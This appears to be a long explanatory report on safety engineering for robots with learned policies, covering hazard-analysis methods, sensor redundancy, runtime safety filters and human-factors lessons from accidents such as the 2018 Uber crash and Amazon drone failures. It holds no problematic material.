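That requirement is sensible but incomplete, because braking gently lengthens the robot's stopping distance. This distance is v²/2a, where v is the robot's speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 25 centimetres, but one that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs a metre. Unless the robot also drives more slowly, gentle braking makes it more likely to run into the child. A lid on the soup would help prevent spills without increasing the stopping distance.

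Chen and colleagues used ARGOS to expand 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people then scored a sample of 108 scenarios, some from ARGOS and some from two simpler ways of prompting a language model. For uncovering rare dangers, ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step answers were repetitive, and one described the danger of slipping six times. An AI judge also preferred ARGOS, but its scores were generally about 1.5 points higher than people's. Only AI scored the finished requirements, where ARGOS's lead over the plain prompt was smaller, at 8.0 to 7.4.

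These scores measure the quality of the dangers ARGOS found, not how many it missed. Comparing its results with a list from experienced safety engineers would be more informative. The starting situations also included vulnerable people, dangerous objects or dangerous surroundings, which makes the search easier. Someone who asks a robot to make tea won't mention that a person will reach for the mug. Chen and colleagues plan to add models that can interpret images, and they intend ARGOS to assist experts rather than replace them.

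Analysts can also handle the large number of possible tasks by starting from harms, as STPA does. The tea robot's rule about splashing distance applies to soup and mop water too, so an analyst can write it without knowing what the owner will ask for. This approach works for common physical dangers but less well for peanuts, which are dangerous to only one member of a household.

### Which method finds more?

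The published studies are less uniformly favourable to STPA than Leveson, who writes that it found more paths to accidents, at lower cost, in all evaluations and comparisons. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in three methods. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, using a different method for each.

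| Method | Average share of the software safety requirements found | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, which is slightly more per minute. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests they divide a combined list of everything the groups found. They don't measure how many requirements all three methods missed. The students also had little experience and only two hours for each task, so professionals might get different results.

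Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system. Of 30 distinct hazards, STPA found 22 and FMEA found 21, with 13 in common. STPA gave more detailed causes but missed eight hazards that FMEA found. This counts against a claim made by engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) claims that STPA can cover the failures that traditional methods identify.

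People who work with automated machines also saw value in combining methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes three one-day workshops held in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants. One workshop was on driverless haul trucks. Participants spent about an hour and a quarter on each of four methods, including STPA and a version of FMEA. The methods produced similar information, and none seemed sufficient alone. In surveys after two of the workshops, participants rated STPA the second most effective method but the hardest to learn.

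*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* offers a likely explanation for the mixed results: FMEA and STPA focus on different aspects of risk. For a robot that could injure someone, it makes sense to use both, because STPA is better suited to problems with commands, timing and people, and FMEA to parts that break. The extra 22 minutes that STPA took in Stuttgart are worth spending to help prevent an injury.

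### Analysts, probabilities and missing hazards

STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and whether those results matched a reference. STPA identified more risks than two similar methods, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) found that, of four methods, STPA agreed best with a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best only because its analyst was the most skilled.

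STPA's four questions prompt an analyst to ask when a stop command might be missing, but the analyst still has to find out that some workers wear yellow vests. A shift supervisor would know this, so there is good reason to include people from the warehouse floor in the analysis. Other methods have the same weakness. An engineer filling in an FMEA table, for example, also has to think of each failure.

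Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it alone to decide what to fix first. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing vehicle blocks the laser scanner's view for 67 milliseconds. Even at full speed, the vehicle travels only 13 centimetres in that time, so this seems much less urgent than three months of declining accuracy, but the list of scenarios doesn't rank them. Zhong and colleagues address this by rating each unsafe command for how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well they could control it.

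Leveson replies that nobody can check very small probabilities until after an accident. The requirement for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries allowed one fire in 10 million flight hours, and two occurred in the first 50,000 hours. If the batteries had met the requirement, the chance of two or more fires in that time would have been about 1 in 80,000. For robots that work with people, *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* adds that data on software failures and human errors are lacking. It is therefore more honest to give rough ratings, like BYD's, than precise probabilities, and rough ratings are enough to rank yellow vests above a brief blind spot.

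These methods also cannot prove that an analyst has found every hazard, as Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge for RL-STPA. But comparing two separate analyses of the same system gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA found 13 of the 22 hazards that STPA found, or 59%. If FMEA also found 59% of all the hazards that exist, the 21 it found imply a total of about 36, six more than the two methods found together. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other.

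Engineers can reduce the danger from hazards that nobody has listed. For example, a gripper too weak to injure a forearm protects the colleague at the workbench no matter what the robot's policy mistakes the forearm for, and it would also protect a hand or an ankle.

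## Backups and independent safety layers

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones switched off their motors in mid-air, four minutes apart, and fell to the ground. The first was about 217 feet above a test range in Oregon and the second about 183 feet up, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report.

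The drones measure their height with lidar, which bounces laser light off the ground. According to Bloomberg, documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a software update that had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. Its false readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing.

It is unclear whether rain played any part, but the evidence for a faulty software update is much stronger. Bloomberg described a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found none in the area that day. The probable cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* mentions only "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which cut the power in flight.

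Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, also had two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. One source suggested this was because the MK27 could land in a customer's garden, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

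Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27. But nothing presses a squat switch at 200 feet, so with switches fitted, the vote would have been two to one against a landing unless a switch had also stuck. Nobody has repeated the flights with switches to test this.

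The NTSB's probable cause supports blaming the software, since both drones would presumably have landed normally without the update. The argument for blaming the missing switches is that one false height reading should never be enough to stop six motors in mid-air. Amazon later gave this second argument some support when it found that dust around Phoenix could also disturb an altitude sensor, and it paused deliveries while it changed the fleet. A switch under the drone would have covered both problems, while correcting the update would not have dealt with dust.

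A simpler repair may also have been possible. A drone cannot descend 200 feet in an instant, so the software could reject any landing signal that contradicts the height it recorded a second earlier. This check would be a new software requirement of the kind Leveson describes. Amazon declined to explain how its altitude system works, so outsiders can't tell whether the MK30 already had one.

### What a second sensor is worth

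Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a safety-relevant function, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Suppose a drone has two sensors, and each gives a wrong reading once in 1,000 landings. If they fail independently, the probability that both are wrong on the same landing is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a bad update or a shared power supply. This is a common-cause failure. If p is each sensor's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

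β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability of a double failure on a landing is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 landings a day would have a double failure about every two days, instead of every 100 days if the sensors were independent.

The shared 5% produces 98% of those double failures, so a third sensor with the same weakness would barely help. Halving the shared portion would nearly halve the risk. Engineers therefore look for hidden connections between a part and its backup. Amazon says its team looked for components that drew on the same power source as their backups. It also disables the drone's main flight computer mid-flight to check that a second one takes over. But a second computer doesn't help if both receive the same false height reading. Ariane 5's two inertial units ran the same software and failed at almost the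 same time.

The benefit of extra sensors also depends on how the software combines them. Suppose each sensor falsely indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights, misses a real landing equally often, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Motors stop in the air | Motors keep running after landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the motors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
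| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

If either of two sensors can stop a drone's motors, adding the second sensor doubles the number of crashes. If both must agree, crashes become rare, but the propellers are more likely to keep spinning near the person collecting the drone. A majority vote reduces both dangers but requires three sensors and voting software, all of which can fail.

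Leveson has warned about this drawback for decades. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) points out that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components. Voting also requires sensors that are usually right. If each of three sensors is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. The paper also mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

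### Programs and networks that fail together

That paper is mainly about whether separately written programs fail independently. If they did, a developer could combine several mediocre programs by majority vote and get a very reliable result. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before all 27 were run on a million more.

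The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume failures are independent make voting look better than it is, but they did not conclude that voting is useless. The programs they tested were short, at 1,004 lines or fewer.

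AI-written programs behave in much the same way. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding tools from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the entrance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the failing programs calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' tools, but none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

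Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did failed about 416 times on average, because most of their members shared a mistake. Voting therefore gives almost no protection against errors that many programs share, though it works well against unusual ones.

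Separately trained neural networks also tend to err on the same inputs, at least in tests of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, each may therefore become safer, but a second model may become less useful as a check on the first.

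*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors coincide when they judge whether statements are true. The average correlation was 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Reading the verdict from a model's internal numbers instead of its answer did not make the errors more independent. If two networks each miss a person once in 1,000 times and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both will miss the same person about once in 4,000 times. Adding the second network therefore reduces misses by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 1,000 if the errors were independent.

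Combining different models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models reduced shared failures, but reliability improved less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently. Robots may do better or worse than language models. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) is closer to robot perception and proposes measuring the reliability of combined detectors object by object. Robots need that level of detail because two networks can agree about nearly everything in a kitchen and both miss the same hand.

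A backup that works differently is probably safer than another network of the same kind. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because copies of a learned component can share its design faults. The MK27's switches are an example, since dust can confuse a laser but does not push in a metal prong. A single cause, such as mud, could still make both switches fail.

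Robots that run the same model share its blind spots. In October 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone hit a construction crane in Arizona, and a second MK30 hit the same crane while the operator was investigating the first collision, FLYING reports. Amazon plans routes around known obstacles such as buildings and power lines, but a crane can go up after the map is made, though that may not be what caused these collisions.

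Using the same model in many robots does not necessarily increase the average number of accidents, but it can cause many to happen at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day. If all their failures have a common cause, all 1,000 fail on the same day about once every three years, and remote staff who could rescue one robot would be unable to rescue all of them.

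### A complex policy and a simple backup

A runtime safety layer is a separate mechanism that checks the policy's commands during operation and can limit, replace or stop them. Many are based on the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. With a learned policy, it works like this:

1. The policy proposes a command.
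2. A monitor predicts where the command would take the robot, and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
3. If it could, the robot carries out the policy's command.
4. If it couldn't, a switch gives control to the backup, which does something simple, such as braking.
5. The policy gets control back once the robot has a comfortable margin again.

For example, a warehouse cart travelling at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop if its backup system slows it at 2 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 20 centimetres before the next check, so the backup must take over while the cart is still at least 1.2 metres from an obstacle.

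*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim of this arrangement is to limit the policy's authority to conditions in which the safety argument still holds. Engineers then don't have to prove that the policy is correct, and can concentrate their proofs, and any certification of the safety function, on a few simple parts.

An independent safety layer might also help with software updates. If the safety argument depends only on the layer, a company can retrain the policy without starting the argument again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this as the main attraction of the design, but argues that a common way of certifying such systems removes the advantage. This could happen if engineers tested the monitor only in situations that the old policy got into, because a new policy could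 take the robot into untested ones.

The quality of the backup limits what the policy may do. A robot that can only brake must stay farther from obstacles than one that can also steer around them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, therefore gave a mobile robot several backups and had it choose between them according to the situation. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, including when it ran a policy trained by imitation.

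### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup is abrupt, and often a small correction would do. A safety filter instead looks for the command closest to the policy's own that keeps the robot within a set of safe states. A common way to define "safe" here is a control barrier function, written h. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter chooses the command u that minimises

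(u − u_policy)²

subject to

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here u_policy is the policy's command, and α is a number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin, h. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. If the robot starts in a safe state and always meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes

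v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, a policy that always asks for 1 metre per second gets these results:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | Approaches at 1 m/s, as the policy asked |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Approaches at 1 m/s, as the policy asked |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Slows to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Slows to 0.1 m/s |
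| 0.5 m | 0 | Comes no closer |

A larger α lets the robot slow down later but requires harder braking. With α = 4, the robot keeps its full speed until the distance is 0.75 metres, then has to brake at up to 4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². That could spill a bowl of hot soup, but the filter doesn't account for this because h contains only a distance.

The robot may also have to retreat to satisfy the filter's condition. If the person is 1 metre away and walking towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, the condition allows the gap to close at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.3 metres per second at least. If a wall blocks its retreat, no available command satisfies the condition.

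### Tests on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* describes a filter of this kind called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the arm's way, and other software locates it with depth cameras. AEGIS then draws an ellipsoid, an egg-like shape, around the object and another around the robot's gripper, and keeps the two ellipsoids apart. The researchers tested it in 1,600 simulated runs with household objects placed near the target or in the arm's path.

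AEGIS located the obstacle only at the start of each run, which is a serious weakness if the obstacle moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a similar filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 90.5% of runs, compared with 90% without any filter. Their own filter, which tracked the obstacles continuously, cut the figure to 30.5%. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, also tracked the hazard, with a filter that covered the robot's wrist and forearm as well as the gripper.

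All three used versions of the same policy, π0.5, though their tasks and obstacles differed.

| Simulated test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *VLSA*, still obstacles, all tasks | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| *VLSA*, still obstacles, long tasks | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, long tasks | 82.0% | 34.0% | 63.5% | 45.5% |
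| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

The filters prevented more than half of the collisions in every row. With AEGIS, the robot also completed more tasks on average, because an arm that knocks things over often hides or displaces the object it needs. But it completed fewer of the long tasks. One explanation in *VLSA* is distribution shift, in which the filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the training data and the policy then fails to recover. Agarwal adds that the policy plans several movements at a time, so it can't account for the filter's corrections until it plans again. Training the policy itself to avoid obstacles should reduce how often the filter intervenes.

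The collision rates with a filter are still far too high for a layer meant to protect people. They overstate the danger somewhat, because the researchers put obstacles where the arm would probably hit them, and Agarwal counts any movement of an object by more than a millimetre. When only direct contact with the robot is counted, his filter reduced the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a real arm, it reduced the runs with contact from 11 in 16 to 3 in 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. That is encouraging, but 16 runs are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail in daily use.

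### Why the guarantees do not hold in practice

The mathematics behind a control barrier function guarantees safety if certain assumptions hold. For AEGIS, these are that the software identifies the right obstacle, locates it accurately and encloses all of it in the ellipsoid. If a person is 0.7 metres away but the cameras place them at 1 metre, the filter in the earlier example allows an approach at 0.5 metres per second when the limit should be 0.2. If the cameras miss the person entirely, the filter imposes no limit.

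*VLSA* attributes most of its remaining collisions to such errors of perception. Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would help less than this implies. In one set of tests, the arm collided in 46% of runs without the filter and 22.4% with it. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and movement from the simulator, the collision rate fell only to 18.4%. The filter did not guard the elbow or upper arm, and it used an approximate model of how the rest of the arm moves. Both perception and control must improve before the guarantee applies to a real robot.

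Filters also differ in what they do when they find no safe command. Agarwal's carries out the policy's original command, which seems a poor default because the filter has just found that command unsafe. He treats this as a limitation and recommends adding a safe fallback. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop instead.

Their filter is also vulnerable to common-cause failure because it uses the policy's internal attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence the policy, to decide what counts as an obstacle. It treats the object that gets the most attention as the target and keeps the arm away from everything else. This works well when the policy is reaching for the right object. But if the policy mistakes a worker's forearm for a tool, the filter may also treat the forearm as the target and let the gripper close on it. A separate laser scanner that slowed the arm whenever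 anything entered the area would not depend on the policy's attention, although it would also slow the arm for harmless objects.

Distance is also a poor measure of many household dangers. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give examples such as spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. The soft toy on the hot stove is another example. A rule that keeps a robot half a metre away from people would also stop it from helping someone out of bed.

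Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that takes camera images and a safety rule in plain language. It estimates whether an action would break the rule and, if so, looks for a similar action that would not. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, and some of the benefit carried over to rules that were not used in training. But the filter is a learned network that processes the scene with the image and language part of a robot policy, so it lacks much of the simplicity that made the backup trustworthy. It may also share errors with a policy built on the same model.

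An independent layer can add a lot of protection against collisions even if the robot's policy stays the same, especially if the layer has its own sensors. It can do much less about dangers that depend on what objects are and what people are doing.

### When stopping is dangerous

A backup needs a safe state to bring the machine to. On a railway, the obvious safe state is with the trains stopped. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected itself, which was safe only because the crew could still fly and land the aircraft by other means.

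A drone that stops its motors falls, as the two MK30s did in Oregon. The MK30's own fallback is what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches from forward to vertical flight, uses its onboard perception to look for a clear spot, and lands there. FLYING reports that one MK30 did this in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, and that nobody was hurt. This is much better than falling, but it requires working motors and perception good enough to tell an empty lawn from one with a child on it. An incorrect height reading could also make the landing dangerous.

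Stopping can also cause trouble on the ground, as with the robot holding a hot pan near a child. Waymo cars blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut, and a stationary car can delay an ambulance even if it hits no one. The safest response depends on what the robot is doing when something goes wrong, so a single stop button cannot cover every case.

Legged robots use their motors to stay upright, so if an emergency stop cuts the power to a standing humanoid, it may collapse onto the person who pressed the button. The American company Agility Robotics has a humanoid that kneels when a person comes near. Kneeling lowers its center of mass and widens its base, so it is less likely to topple and has a shorter distance to fall.

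But kneeling takes time. If it took three seconds, a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second would cover 4.2 metres before it finished, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than that. The robot also has to keep its balance on the way down. In Figure's humanoid, a trained network does the balancing, so a backup that bypassed every learned component would need another way to keep the robot from falling over.

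## Operators, bystanders and remote staff

Guards and safety filters mostly protect people while a robot is working normally. But robots also jam, drop things and stop without warning, and then someone has to go past the guard to fix them. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with or near machines. It matters to both sides of this dispute because people are often the last safeguard against a policy's mistake, and they also switch safeguards off.

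### Who robots have hurt at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 cases. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or crushed the worker. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The register describes the job in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Robert Williams had similarly climbed into the rack at Flat Rock because the machine's count was wrong. For traditional robots, Layne mainly advises keeping people out of the guarded area, and shutting off and locking out the power before anyone goes in for non-routine work.

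Maintenance probably takes up a small part of the time people spend near robots, so its share of the deaths understates its danger. If maintenance took up 5% of that time (a guess), an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work.

Severe injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in reports to the federal workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mainly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

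*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance, and the rest during installation or preparation. Even during operation, the typical accidents happened outside routine work, for example when workers removed foreign material without stopping the robot properly.

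These records support the system view's prediction that many accidents will involve maintenance and handovers, but they are much less useful for measuring risk. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had earlier identified at least 61 robot deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks the limited keyword search may have missed some cases. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that robot injuries have no standard classification code and injury databases don't describe in detail how each injury happened.

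Trends are also hard to interpret. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) examined 1,076 claims and found that the yearly number fell by 51% over the period. They suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which would be evidence for the view that robot safety is a matter of system safety engineering. But they had no reliable count of employees, so they couldn't calculate injury rates, and 55% of the claims didn't indicate whether the robot was in a cage.

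None of these studies can show whether learned policies make robots safer or more dangerous. Most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots, and they end in 2017, before vision-language-action models existed. A traditional robot repeats the same movements, so a technician can learn where it is safe to stand. A robot running a learned policy may move differently each time, which would make that harder, but it might also recognise the technician and stop. If it drops fewer parts, people will also have fewer jams to clear.

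### Inattention, confusion and shortcuts

People pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works. Researchers call this automation complacency. According to Visual Expert, a site about human factors in accidents, even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduce people's vigilance and slow their responses.

A supervisor's loss of attention can cancel out an improvement in the robot's policy. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours, and its supervisor misses one mistake in 20. One mistake then goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. A better policy makes a mistake only once every 1,000 hours, so a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year has two mistakes to catch each year instead of 20. If the supervisor gets bored and misses half of them, one mistake still goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why the most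 awkward stage may come when a policy makes too few mistakes to hold its supervisor's attention but still too many to run unsupervised.

Someone who is paying close attention can still be hurt if they are confused about what a machine will do next. A robot that is standing still may have finished its job or lost power, or it may be waiting for a signal. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed them. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine automatically began its next cycle.

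Learned policies could add to this confusion. When Figure's robot missed its grasp and tried again from another angle, nobody was reaching for the same object. In a kitchen, someone may see the first attempt fail, assume the robot has given up, and put a hand in its way. A light or sound before each new attempt would help and wouldn't require a better policy.

People also bypass safeguards to keep production going. Suppose a line jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift and a proper lockout takes five minutes. A worker who follows the rule loses an hour of production, while one who reaches in for 20 seconds each time loses four minutes. If managers count only output, the careful worker looks worse every day until there is an accident. More training will do little to change this. A quicker lockout or fewer jams would remove much of the temptation, and a better control policy for the robot might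 reduce the jams.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. They also examined three companies' risk assessments, which listed 70 hazards in total. None of the assessments covered the operator's state or habits, although in two of the workplaces people handled parts less than two metres from a robot with no barrier.

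### The 2018 Uber death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour.

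| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
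| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, and the system reported no faults. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't tell that she was walking across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet, even within Uber's limits on hard braking. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before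 impact.

The braking design made the effects of the late recognition worse. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her to do so. If full braking after the delay could no longer prevent the collision, the car only slowed gently.

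By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software could no longer stop the car in time. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 18, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could increase, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles an hour.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled both whenever its software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. This separate safety layer would therefore probably have saved Herzberg.

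The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Visual Expert calls that conclusion highly surprising, because the NTSB accepted that people monitor automation badly and still listed the company's failings only as contributing factors.

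Uber had given the operator a job that was easy to do badly. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera pointed at the operator, but the company rarely checked the recordings. The testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the actions of the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", by which he meant the company's ineffective safety culture.

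Better perception would probably have prevented this death, which supports the better-policy answer, but so would Volvo's brakes or an operator who was watching the road, which supports the system answer. These safeguards were not independent, because the same management decisions weakened several of them at once, much as the failure of a shared power supply can disable both a part and its backup. Uber could tolerate poor perception and delayed braking only because it relied on the operator, and then it removed her colleague and seldom checked whether she was watching.

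### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions. Fortune quotes a resident who saw five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

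Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, the normal rule for human drivers, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. City officials asked people to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

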